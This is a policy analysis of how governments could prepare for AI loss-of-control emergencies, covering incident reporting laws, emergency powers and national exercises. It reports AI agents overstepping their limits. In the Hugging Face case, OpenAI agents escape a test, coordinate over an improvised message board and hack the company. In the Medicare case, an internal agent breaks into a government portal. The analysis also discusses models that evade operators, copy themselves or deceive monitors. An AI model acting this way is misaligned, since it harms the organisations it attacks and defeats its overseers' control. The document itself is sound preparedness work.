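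The more detailed document is a set of guidelines that TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued in September 2025 after a draft the previous December. The guidelines sort generative AI incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. They also adopt the four phases that Chinese law prescribes for every emergency: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. The company providing the AI service prepares for incidents, monitors its system, acts quickly when something goes wrong and then reviews what it did.

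That is much more than Britain or the United States has published, but it is aimed at companies and mainly at other problems. Zhang and colleagues say that China's current measures chiefly address harmful content and security breaches, and that its mechanisms for reducing catastrophic risk remain underdeveloped. They want regulators to require tests for dangerous abilities and make developers commit in advance to what they will do if a model has them. They focus more on prevention than on response, comparing their proposals to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. A Chinese official facing an escaped model would find AI on the national list and a procedure for the company, but Zhang and colleagues describe no official threshold for loss of control at which the official should take over from the company.

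Chinese regulators acted outside an emergency in early 2026, when the AI agent OpenClaw spread quickly through companies and local governments. Central regulators restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies. The national computer emergency team warned that it could misunderstand instructions and delete important data, and an industry alliance told organisations to monitor the agent and shut down anything that behaved abnormally. Existing bodies took these steps quickly, but the agent was not evading detection, and its users could stop using it.

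In its National AI Plan of December 2025, the Australian government committed to handling AI incidents through the existing Australian Government Crisis Management Framework, and said it was working out how AI harms fit in. The framework assigns a lead minister, a coordinating department and a national plan to each type of hazard, but it does not include AI among them. *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026), an article in The Strategist, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's commentary site, called for an explicit AI category and a dedicated plan under it.

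The title overstates China's progress, since a place on a list and a guide for companies are not a government plan. But the proposal is practical. Planners would get to know AI developers, data centre operators and safety researchers before a crisis, and tell them what the government might ask. They would decide who can authorise each type of measure, such as restricting access to a model or rolling back a service, and find out which essential services would suffer. Because the models and companies are mostly abroad, the plan would also need working lines of communication with other governments, especially Washington.

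### Whether AI needs a plan of its own

The Strategist argues that without a separate plan, Australian officials would probably fall back on the cyber plan, which covers events that affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data. If an AI system guides someone through making a biological weapon, no one has broken into anything. If a model evades its operators and copies itself, the harm comes from what the model does, and a cyber team may be looking for an attacker who does not exist. The cybersecurity minister would lead by default, the wrong people would be handling the response, and the playbook would not help them.

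This is the best argument for a separate AI plan, and it also applies to Britain and the United States. It is strongest for loss of control. The cyber plan works more or less as intended when criminals use AI in a cyberattack, and a pandemic plan would cover much of the response to a biological weapon even if its makers had used AI. The biological example therefore supports a special rule for reporting dangerous conversations more than it supports a separate AI plan.

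Defenders of existing plans can point out that nobody may know at first that AI is involved. If a hospital's computers stop working at night, for example, the duty officer may not be able to tell whether the cause is a bad update, a criminal or a rogue AI system. With a separate plan for each cause, the officer would have to choose one before knowing which applies. A general plan can be used straight away, and its users have already practised it. Much of the work would also be the same whatever the cause, as American planners found after 2001 when they compared the tasks that very different emergencies required.

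Past crises give this side some support. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), Chatham House found that crises speed up the use of existing mechanisms and "rarely create them from scratch". In the financial crisis of 2007–08, central banks and finance ministries already had the authority to act, and leaders turned the existing G20 into the main forum for economic policy. When the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in a day in 2017, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was new, but its technical reputation allowed it to coordinate the response. In the COVID-19 pandemic, the World Health Organization had no means of enforcement and had already lost influence, and it could not take charge. The report concludes that crisis governance works best when it uses existing institutions, expertise and monitoring.

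The WannaCry case also shows some drawbacks of relying on existing arrangements. Private companies led the first response, and people shared much of the information through personal contacts. Some hospital trusts shut down their own systems as a precaution because central advice came too late, and the government centralised its response to cyber crises only afterwards. An independent researcher stopped the spread that evening by buying a domain name. Informal arrangements were enough for malware that could be stopped so simply, but officials could not count on the same luck with an AI system that changed its behaviour.

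The three cases are also indirect evidence for emergency planners. Chatham House chose them to study how crises lead to new international governance, so it counts lasting reform as success, even though reform may follow a bad response. The finding is also compatible with having AI plans, since Chatham House itself recommends pre-defined conditions that activate a national response, national crisis units, and a formal crisis role for the AI safety institutes. It wants governments to set these up in advance, building on existing organisations, and notes that politicians would have to settle rivalries with the bodies that already have authority in this area.

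None of the proposals calls for a separate command system for AI. The Strategist proposes an AI plan inside Australia's general framework, using the same national mechanism for bringing people together. Britain already works this way, with plans for single risks under the Amber Book. The remaining disagreement is over whether AI should have its own triggers, contact list and technical lead.

For loss of control, the case for all three looks strong. A model acting on its own may never set off a cyber plan's usual triggers, and a general plan will not contain the night-time phone number of a developer's security team. The agency leading the technical work need not lead the whole response. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* uses the humanitarian cluster system as its template. Governments and aid agencies developed that system after the poor international response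 to the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, and it names a lead agency in advance for each type of work, such as shelter, health or telecommunications. In a British version, the AI Security Institute might examine the model, the National Cyber Security Centre protect the networks and the health ministry look after the hospitals, with the Cabinet Office in overall charge.

Even with this compromise, switching plans would be difficult. The response to the hospital failure would start under the general or cyber plan, and somebody would have to notice that the evidence pointed to an AI system and bring in the AI plan's contacts and measures. Planners could write a rule for when to do this. For example, the cyber team could be required to call the AI Security Institute whenever a fault returns after engineers remove it and they can find no human intruder. Planners could test the rule in an exercise without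 telling participants that AI is the cause, and evaluators would record how long the cyber team kept looking for a hacker.

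## Incident reports and emergency powers

An incident plan is of little use unless someone tells the government that an incident has begun and the law lets the government respond. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 4 September, Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science, innovation and technology committee, wrote to Narayan. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what reporting requirements covered such incidents, whether Narayan thought them adequate, and whether voluntary commitments by AI companies were still enough.

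Britain has no reporting law written for AI developers. California has one, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's main reporting rule is in force but has almost nothing to apply to yet.

### Who has to report, and to whom

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, with fines of up to $1 million per violation (CalMatters, 2025). It covers "frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026) listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known examples. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must report it within 24 hours to a police force,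 public safety agency or other authority with jurisdiction, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack. The most urgent reports may so bypass the emergency office.

California's AI transparency law defines a reportable incident narrowly. A summary by the law firm Fisher Phillips, *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models*, gives loss of control as an example, but under the statute loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. The same is true of the theft of a model's weights. Developers must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, which an analysis by the California Assembly put at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The last category is a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring. This counts even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception makes a catastrophe materially more likely and did not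 happen in a test designed to provoke it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Lawmakers amended it to bring it closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the most extensive duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and that penalties are now at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later violations. Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. Members of the public can also report incidents, and each report must state whether the incident involved a model in use inside the company, according to the insurance publisher IRMI.

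Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, to report serious incidents. They normally have 15 days, but only 10 for a death and two for a widespread infringement of the law or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure (European Commission, *Article 73*). Providers may send an incomplete report first and the rest later. They must tell the authorities before their investigators alter the system in a way that could hide the cause.

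The EU amended the act in July 2026 but kept the general start date of 2 August 2026, which applies to providers' duty to report incidents under Article 73. The amendments postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for most uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then come under the rules only if their designs change significantly. The reporting duty therefore covers a category of systems that does not yet legally exist.

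A second European duty is more useful for loss of control. Under Article 55, companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk must report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. This duty began in August 2025, and the July amendments did not postpone it. The code of practice for these companies sets a five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying its own weights out of the company's systems.

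| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2026, but high-risk rules start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers of high-risk systems |
| What counts | Mainly deaths, injuries, catastrophes and dangerous deception | Critical safety incidents, on a model close to California's | Death or serious harm to health, disrupted infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, serious damage to property or the environment |
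| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 15, 10 or 2 days |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services, or another authority in urgent cases | Office in the Department of Financial Services | National market regulator, or the AI Office for a company's systems built on its own model |
| Duty to respond | Review reports and summarise them once a year | Issue a report once a year | Take appropriate measures within seven days |
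| Duty to rehearse | None | None | None |

California has chosen the most promising recipient for emergency planners, its Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to wildfires and earthquakes and regularly holds exercises. But the law requires the office only to review incident reports and, from January 2027, to give the Legislature an annual account of them. The office may pass reports to the federal government but need not. European regulators have the firmest duty to act, but their measures come from product safety law. They have a week to act, which is reasonable for recalling a faulty appliance, but an AI model could spread to many countries in that time.

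### Hugging Face: the victim knew before the developer

The July breach shows that a company can see warning signs without realizing it has anything to report. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and found agents accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity, which they traced to agents using the board to move through the network. On-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

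The main attack on Hugging Face began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face detected and contained the intruder. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company attributed the break-in to an autonomous AI agent system but could not say whose it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. By then the FBI knew of the attack, according to a Reuters investigation that Paganini (2026) summarised. OpenAI publicly named its own models on 21 July, about ten days after the weekend of the attack (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*).

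The American reporting laws would have changed very little. Nobody was killed or injured, so the breach did not meet California's test for loss of control. A lawyer could argue that the agents had deceived their developer, but another could reply that they were trying to complete a hacking test. Even if California's law applied, its 15-day deadline would have run from when OpenAI discovered the breach, and OpenAI went public within a few days of that. New York's 72-hour deadline might have saved a day or so.

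A rule requiring companies to report near misses could have made a difference, because OpenAI received a warning on 27 June. A 72-hour limit would have brought a report to the government by 30 June, eight days before the main attack. Under California's 15-day limit, the report could have arrived as late as 12 July, at the height of the attack. Both cases assume that someone at OpenAI would have recognised the alert as a near miss. The employees who decided that the test could continue would probably also have decided that there was nothing to report. OpenAI later wrote that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". A workable rule would therefore need to name an observable event, such as an agent reaching the internet from a test that was supposed to be sealed.

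For several days, the only people who could have switched the agents off did not know the agents were theirs. Hugging Face managed without their help, but a government facing a more capable system might not. It would first ask every AI company whether the system was theirs, and no current reporting law requires a company to check and reply.

### The Medicare portal: 83 days to an email

The Australian case went the other way, because the victim had noticed nothing. Early on 19 June an internal OpenAI agent, working on a research task about medical spending, broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It retrieved public and non-public data, though OpenAI later found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed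 from documents that the government tabled in parliament:

- By 12 August OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident, which it found while reviewing billions of past agent runs.
- On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, about a "security vulnerability". It used an address meant for tip-offs from the public.
- On 11 September, almost 36 hours later, staff found the email in a daily check of the inbox.
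- On 15 September, after a weekend, they confirmed that the vulnerability was real.
- Nine days after the email, the news reached the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute.

OpenAI took 54 days to find the breach and another 29 to tell anyone, and the government then took nine days to share the news internally. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026).

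If OpenAI had been required to report within 24 hours of its 12 August record, the news would have reached Canberra 28 days sooner than the email did. A 72-hour limit would have saved 26 days, and a 15-day limit 14. None of these limits would have shortened the first 54 days; only better monitoring inside the company could have done that. Most of the nine-day delay inside government would have been avoided, without any change to the law, by a published address monitored by a duty officer and a rule on whom that officer calls.

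Australia has begun to write such rules. On 10 November the government accepted 18 recommendations from a rapid review of the incident, though it did not release the review itself. Under the recommendation on reporting, the government would only "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", covering misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The package also includes options for a criminal offence of failing to prevent such incidents. Some press reports described the plans less tentatively, including The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). The laws would start in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026).

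The two breaches suggest that both developers and victims should have a duty to report. Hugging Face, the victim, could have told the authorities about its intruder weeks before any deadline for OpenAI expired. Services Australia could not have reported a break-in it had not seen. Both breaches also involved models that OpenAI was using internally, which is a problem for some of the more ambitious proposals. In *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposed that American developers write a "national security case" before releasing a model, arguing with evidence that it poses no unacceptable danger. Any event that weakened a claim in that case would count as an incident, and the developer would have 24 hours to report it. This definition handles near misses well, because an agent that escaped its limits would undermine the claim that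 the limits worked, even if it did no harm. But the regime covers only models that the public can use. Ortega notes that developers could write such cases for internal models too, and after the summer of 2026 covering those models looks more urgent than covering public ones.

### What a British minister could order

Britain's main emergency law is the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which the government was reviewing in 2026. Part 1 covers planning by local responders. Part 2 lets the government make temporary laws, called emergency regulations, without waiting for Parliament. The King normally makes them on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can act alone if waiting for the King would cause serious delay.

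The regulations can do almost anything that an Act of Parliament can do. Suppose the escaped model from the earlier sections, which has copied itself to rented cloud computers, starts disrupting hospitals. Ministers could order British data centres to disconnect the machines, require cloud companies to hand over customer records, and tell network operators to block traffic. They could also requisition or destroy property.

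Three conditions apply. An emergency must have happened or be about to happen, the regulations must be urgently necessary, and existing law must be too slow or too weak. An emergency is an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or, through war or terrorism, national security. Damage to human welfare includes loss of life and the disruption of energy, money, communications or health services, so the hospital attack clearly qualifies. Before the model has harmed anyone, ministers would have to argue that its escape already threatened such damage. Government lawyers could reasonably disagree about that, and their debate would take up the hours when containment was easiest. They could work through the question in advance in a tabletop exercise.

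The regulations must be proportionate and compatible with human rights law. They cannot ban strikes or create offences that carry more than three months in prison. They lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. They also have no force abroad, where the developer and most of the computers would probably be.

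Ministers also have narrower powers. Under the Communications Act 2003, they can have the regulator Ofcom suspend a telecoms provider's right to operate for reasons of public safety or national security. That might isolate a network, but doing so would also cut off everyone else who uses it. No British statute gives a minister a specific power to order a company to withdraw an AI model. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience wanted its proposed emergency powers to fill that gap.

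### What an American president could order

American emergency law is a collection of separate powers, most of which Congress wrote for wars, sanctions and natural disasters. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a president who declares an emergency must name the other statutes they will use. Each of the statutes likely to be used in an AI emergency covers only part of the problem.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 allows the president to block transactions and freeze property in which foreigners have an interest, but only in response to a threat that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. The act could cover a Chinese model or a foreign customer of an American cloud company. It is poorly suited to an American company's own model running on American computers.

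The Communications Act of 1934 comes closest to a shutdown power. It lets the president close radio stations in a national emergency, and wire communication facilities during a war or threat of war. It is unclear whether a data centre counts as such a facility, and a misbehaving AI system is not obviously a threat of war. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president give government orders priority and collect information from industry. President Biden's executive order on AI, since rescinded, used the act to require developers to report on their largest models, but nobody has used the act to stop a company from running its software. The Stafford Act of 1988 funds help after disasters and gives the government no power over AI companies.

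A president who acted without a statute would have a weak legal case. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to keep them working during the Korean War, because Congress had not authorised it.

The most practical existing tool may be an ordinary warrant. In April 2021 a federal court allowed the FBI to delete malicious code from hundreds of computers running Microsoft's email software without asking the owners first. Agents might remove copies of an escaped model in the same way. But a warrant requires evidence of a crime, and if nobody intended the escape, prosecutors might struggle to say who had committed one.

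In many emergencies, the developer would want the government's help and would not need an order. Emergency powers matter most when a company refuses to cooperate or when a third party needs legal protection. A cloud provider that cut off thousands of customers to stop one model could face claims from all of them, and a government order could help it defend against those claims.

European regulators have some powers that the Americans lack. Since the July amendments, the AI Office supervises systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, including most of the well-known chatbots. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes clearer powers to inspect companies remotely and on site. Officials can demand access to a system, seal premises in the EU, and restrict or withdraw a system from the market. They can also fine a company up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover for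 each day that it fails to comply. These procedures involve preliminary findings and rights of defence, so they are unlikely to work within hours. Withdrawing a system from the market also does not affect copies that nobody is selling.

### Proposals for new powers

In Britain, incident reporting rules and emergency powers would most likely come through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was before the House of Lords in October 2026. The version the government introduced in 2025 would extend existing cybersecurity duties to data centres and to companies that manage other organisations' computer systems. Those companies would have to give an initial warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a full report within 72. Ministers could also direct regulated companies to act when a cyber threat endangered national security, and this power might extend to ordering a data centre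 to disconnect a machine.

But the bill's duties fall on the operators of essential services, not on AI developers. In a British version of the Medicare breach, the 24 hours would start only when the health service noticed the intrusion. In Australia, that happened when an employee opened the developer's email.

Five weeks after Onwurah's letter, Narayan told Parliament that the government was considering how to strengthen the regime against loss of control. Narayan's examples were identifying and reporting near misses, reducing AI-driven risk across organisations, and learning from incidents. Near-miss reporting is the right response to the Hugging Face case, provided the duty covers the developer. Narayan did not propose a power to shut down an AI system. The October package would therefore do more to improve the information reaching a future incident team than to expand what the team could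 lawfully do with it.

The Federation of American Scientists noted that bipartisan US legislation in the summer of 2026 raised the possibility of government intervention to shut down dangerous AI systems. An earlier bill, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would have made developers submit advanced models to a Department of Energy testing programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day for deploying a model without complying. This would give the government some control over a model's release, but it would be less useful against a model that had got out before release.

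The executive branch has meanwhile relied on cooperation. Under Executive Order 14409, the government asks developers for up to 30 days of early access to models that pass a classified threshold for cyber ability, according to the Federation. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models pass. Officials may learn a great deal about a model's abilities from this access, but developers can decline, and the order does not address models that misbehave in the company's own laboratory.

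Ortega's proposal combines incident reporting with emergency powers. The agency that receives the 24-hour report would coordinate emergency containment where appropriate. Afterwards it could examine the system, find the cause, and require every relevant developer to fix the same weakness. The proposal follows American regulation of aviation, nuclear power and dangerous biological research, where the same system covers reporting an accident and acting on it. Australia may end up with something similar, since its government plans a dedicated regulator with "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

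### The civil-liberties objection

One objection to emergency powers over AI is that a government could use them to switch off a system that is inconvenient rather than dangerous. More than a billion people use AI, many of them to write, look things up or ask questions they would not put to an official. An order against a widely used model would stop a great deal of lawful activity at once, and ministers would be relying on evidence the public could not see.

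The United States had a similar debate in 2010, when Senators Joseph Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper proposed emergency powers over the networks that run critical infrastructure. Opponents called the bill an internet kill switch. In January 2011, Egypt's government cut off most of the country's internet during mass protests. The senators reintroduced their bill the next month with an explicit ban on shutting down the internet and a way for companies to challenge decisions in court, but Congress did not pass it.

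Incident reporting raises a milder version of the same worry. Reports can contain users' conversations or trade secrets, so governments keep them confidential. In California, only officials with a specific need to know can see reports about models in internal use. Confidentiality protects companies and security, but the public has to trust that somebody has read the reports.

Supporters of new powers can answer that the government already has broader ones. A minister with no specific power to isolate an AI system would have to use the Civil Contingencies Act, under which the government can rewrite almost any law for a month. A narrow power, limited to named measures against a system that meets a published threshold, would carry much less risk. Ministers could also use it earlier, before the damage was severe enough to justify more drastic action.

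The reply has merit, but the COVID-19 pandemic exposed a weakness in it. The government imposed lockdowns under a narrower public health statute from 1984 instead of the Civil Contingencies Act, and the 1984 statute had weaker checks. Its urgent procedure gave Parliament 28 days to approve the rules, compared with seven under the Civil Contingencies Act, and the Commons did not debate the lockdown regulations of March 2020 until May. A narrow power is also easier to use, so ministers are likely to use it more often.

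An AI shutdown power would need its own safeguards, at least as strong as those on the broad emergency power. Parliament could require a vote within seven days, automatic expiry, a quick appeal to a judge who can see secret evidence, and compensation for customers who lose service through no fault of their own. The appeal is the hardest to arrange, because a court might need days to hear technical evidence about a system that could do serious harm in hours. Ministers would probably have to act first and justify the order afterwards, as they already may under the 2004 act. How much that worries people will depend on how drastic the first step is. Isolating a single company's test machines for 48 hours harms almost nobody, and a judge can easily reverse it. Withdrawing a public model that millions of people rely on is much more drastic, and the law could require more evidence for it.

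## Getting AI emergencies onto national exercise calendars

Officials who may have to order an AI system shut down within hours need to practise with the people who would carry out the order. Small exercises can teach much of this, but only the largest bring together ministers, local responders and private companies. Governments hold very few of those, so planners have to choose between an AI emergency and other scenarios, such as pandemics, wars and hurricanes.

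### Britain's yearly exercise

Britain's National Exercise Programme schedules annual top-level exercises, known as Tier 1. *Emergencies* (2025), an answer to Parliament in October 2025 by Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis, says that a Tier 1 exercise requires a response from the centre of government and involves the devolved governments, regional and local responders, and relevant businesses and charities. Jarvis said that departments take part fully, at the level of ministers and senior officials. That is firmer than the Resilience Academy's guidance, which only asks departments to presume that someone senior will attend.

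The 2025 exercise rehearsed a pandemic caused by a new infectious disease. The health department led it, with every other department taking part and thousands of participants from across the UK. The government expected it to be the largest exercise in the country's history. It was the first of its kind in nearly a decade, though officials had spent several of those years responding to a real pandemic.

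Officials choose exercise subjects by looking for system-wide weaknesses and gaps in national capabilities. AI loss of control could therefore qualify without an entry in the National Risk Register, but in practice the missing entry makes this harder because officials measure capability gaps against the scenarios for listed risks.

The response capability for AI agents that ministers announced in October 2026 offers a way round this. Once a team has the job of responding to AI incidents, the Cabinet Office can ask whether the team could do it. Smaller exercises would have to come first, because a rehearsal with thousands of participants would waste money if the plan were unfinished. Other subjects, such as home defence (protecting the country itself during a war), would also be strong candidates for the yearly place on the exercise calendar.

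### The American programme

The US Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act of 2006 requires FEMA to test the country's readiness for catastrophic incidents at least every two years. FEMA does this through a National Level Exercise, which ends in a full-scale exercise with thousands of participants, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *National Level Exercises* (2026). The latest began in April 2026 and will finish in 2027. In its scenario, a transnational terrorist organisation facilitates cyberattacks that damage critical infrastructure, and participants must coordinate the response to the consequences. The participants include the state of Colorado, federal agencies and the trade association for investor-owned electricity companies.

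FEMA runs these exercises but does not directly choose their focus. The Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that players portrayed in RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, often guides their design. The committee also sets priorities for the wider National Exercise Program, which FEMA's *About the National Exercise Program* describes as a four-year cycle. FEMA's *Principals' Exercise Priorities* lists the 2023–2026 priorities as climate resilience, complex incident coordination, the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, public health emergencies, supply chains and recovery.

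None of these priorities mentions AI, but complex incident coordination could easily include it. That priority covers any severe disruption that takes a lot of coordination to manage, even one that may never lead to a disaster declaration under the Stafford Act. An AI system that spread widely without damaging buildings could qualify. States can also apply once a year for free help with designing and running exercises, and their requests don't have to match a priority. California, whose emergency office already receives incident reports from AI developers, could ask for help with an AI exercise without waiting for federal action. The current priorities run only to 2026, so the committee will soon have a chance to add AI to the next set.

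Congress has required regular exercises for a specific threat before. In 1996, worried about the spread of weapons of mass destruction after the Soviet collapse, it ordered five years of annual exercises on chemical and biological attacks. Two years later the Senate Appropriations Committee complained that "few of the top officials of agencies have ever fully participated" in preparedness exercises, and called for one that included all the key personnel. This led to TOPOFF, short for Top Officials, a series that included four full-scale exercises between 2000 and 2007.

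This is a good precedent for AI, because Congress acted on a threat that had not yet caused a national disaster. A drawback was that all the TOPOFF exercises rehearsed terrorist attacks, and federal agencies were largely unprepared when Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005. Congress responded with the 2006 law, which covers catastrophic incidents of every kind as well as terrorism. Its wording is broad enough to include an AI disaster, so the Principals Committee could choose one as an exercise scenario without new legislation.

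### How often AI could have a turn

Neither government publishes a list of future subjects, so any estimate of how often AI would be chosen depends on assumptions. If Britain keeps to one Tier 1 exercise a year and officials rotate evenly through eight subjects, AI's turn would come every eight years. The eight subjects assumed here are pandemics, home defence, a national power failure, cyberattacks, terrorism, severe weather, nuclear or chemical accidents, and AI loss of control. If the government also held a pandemic exercise every three years, as the COVID-19 inquiry recommended, the other seven subjects would share the remaining two exercises in each three-year period, and each would come up every ten and a half years on average.

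The interval is longer in the United States. The Congressional Research Service says the national exercises alternate between adversaries and natural disasters, which would mean one exercise on adversaries every four years. If AI shared those exercises equally with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and attacks by hostile states, it would be the subject of one every 16 years.

| Assumption | Time between AI exercises |
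|---|---|
| Britain: one exercise a year, eight subjects in strict rotation | 8 years |
| Britain: a pandemic exercise every third year, seven other subjects sharing the rest | 10.5 years |
| United States: one exercise every two years, half on adversaries, four adversary subjects in rotation | 16 years |
| Britain: AI reserved every fourth place | 4 years |
| United States: AI added as a complication to every national exercise | 2 years |

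In the United States, the alternation between natural disasters and adversaries has already slipped, with an earthquake scenario in 2022 followed by a hurricane in 2024. Exercises on adversaries fell in 2016, 2020 and 2026, and the last two both concerned cyberattacks. FEMA also cancelled most of the 2020 exercise because it needed its staff for COVID-19. A subject that loses its place to a real emergency might wait another full rotation.

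Ministers who take their own warnings about AI seriously could schedule exercises on it more often than on other subjects. But even one every four years would be infrequent. At the pace the AI Security Institute has measured, the length of the cyber tasks that leading models can complete would double more than nine times over four years. Officials would have to rewrite almost all of the exercise, and many of the original participants would have changed jobs.

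The easiest way to get AI onto an exercise calendar is to add it as a complication to an exercise about something else. The 2024 American exercise was about a hurricane hitting Hawaii, but its designers added cyberattacks on Guam that made the supply problems worse, along with the first guiding objective on climate change. Future exercises could include AI in the same way. In a cyberattack scenario, for example, terrorists might lose control of the AI agents they had used, so the attack would continue after the police arrested the terrorists. Participants would have to decide whom to call when there was nobody left to negotiate with or arrest.

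The drawback of adding an AI problem to a hurricane or blackout exercise is that participants would have little time for it. Most would be restoring power and would never deal with the AI system, and those who did might have an hour for a problem that deserves two days. Such an exercise would test whether an AI problem reaches the right officials better than it would test containment. To test containment, governments would need smaller, more frequent exercises with developers and cloud companies, which would not take up a slot for a top-level exercise. They could then save a top-level exercise for testing whether the whole government could cope if containment failed, which only a large exercise can do.

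### The 2022 Act and its missing exercise

The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 is the strongest legal basis found so far for a national exercise that could cover AI. The Act concerns threats severe enough to destroy critical infrastructure or significantly harm human civilisation. The examples in the U.S. Code include pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and "intentional or accidental threats arising from the use and development of emerging technologies". Congress did not name AI, but the word "accidental" covers a loss of control that nobody intended.

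The Act sets out three steps, and the exercise is the last. First, the Department of Homeland Security and FEMA had to coordinate an assessment of the risks over the next 30 years and report to Congress by 23 December 2023. RAND (2024) produced the global assessment for them, including a chapter on AI. The department published it in late October 2024, about ten months after the deadline. Pielke's *Global Existential Risks* (2024) called it the first assessment under the Act. The next report is due in December 2033.

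The second step is a strategy for keeping civilians alive and safe in a catastrophe. The department must add it as an annex to each federal plan that governs how agencies work together. Planners must assume much harsher conditions than they would for an ordinary disaster plan, with several kinds of infrastructure out of action, state and local governments largely unable to function, and the armed forces unable to help much. They must also identify the legal powers the government would use.

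For the third step, the U.S. Code requires FEMA's administrator to "lead an exercise as part of the national exercise program" to test the strategy. The exercise is due within a year of the annex. Within another year, the department must send Congress an after-action report. It must also recommend any further powers that agencies need.

Nearly four years after the Act passed, there appears to be no public record that the department finished the annex or that FEMA held the exercise. The Congressional Research Service's July 2026 account of the national exercises goes back to 2014 and mentions neither. FEMA could still have held a smaller exercise, since the Act requires only that the exercise be part of the programme.

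The Act's drafting may help to explain this. Congress set a deadline for the assessment but not for the annex, and the exercise is due only once the annex exists. A department that never completes the annex breaks the Act's general instruction to write one, but its exercise is never overdue. Congress also asked for only one exercise.

Even if FEMA held the exercise, it might teach little about AI. The strategy covers food, shelter and medical care whatever the cause of the disaster, so an exercise about an asteroid would satisfy the law. In an AI scenario, participants would practise looking after people while the system was still running, but the Act would not require them to practise finding it or shutting it down. The requirement to list legal powers could be more valuable, because an honest list would show Congress how poorly existing emergency laws cover a case where an American company's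 model is running on American computers.

Congress could fix much of this with a short amendment that set a date for the annex, made the exercise recurring, and required at least one AI scenario. The amendment would be easier to pass than a new regulatory regime because it would place no duties on companies, but that also means companies could choose not to take part.

### Bills in Congress

Congress has passed laws requiring exercises on much narrower subjects. The Terrorist and Foreign Fighter Travel Exercise Act of 2019 amended the section of the U.S. Code that governs the National Exercise Program. In June 2026 the House received the *Civil Preparedness for Agroterrorism Exercise Act of 2026*, a bill about terrorist attacks on farming and food. Legislators who wanted an AI exercise could take the same approach, but the two most relevant AI bills do not require one.

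Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, comes closest to addressing loss of control. Besides the compulsory testing programme, it defines a "loss-of-control scenario" in seven parts, any one of which is enough to qualify. Some are what an emergency planner would expect, such as an AI system that subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms. Others are very broad. They cover a system that behaves contrary to its instructions or operates beyond the scope its operators intended, which would include the shopping agent that bought something when its user wanted only a price.

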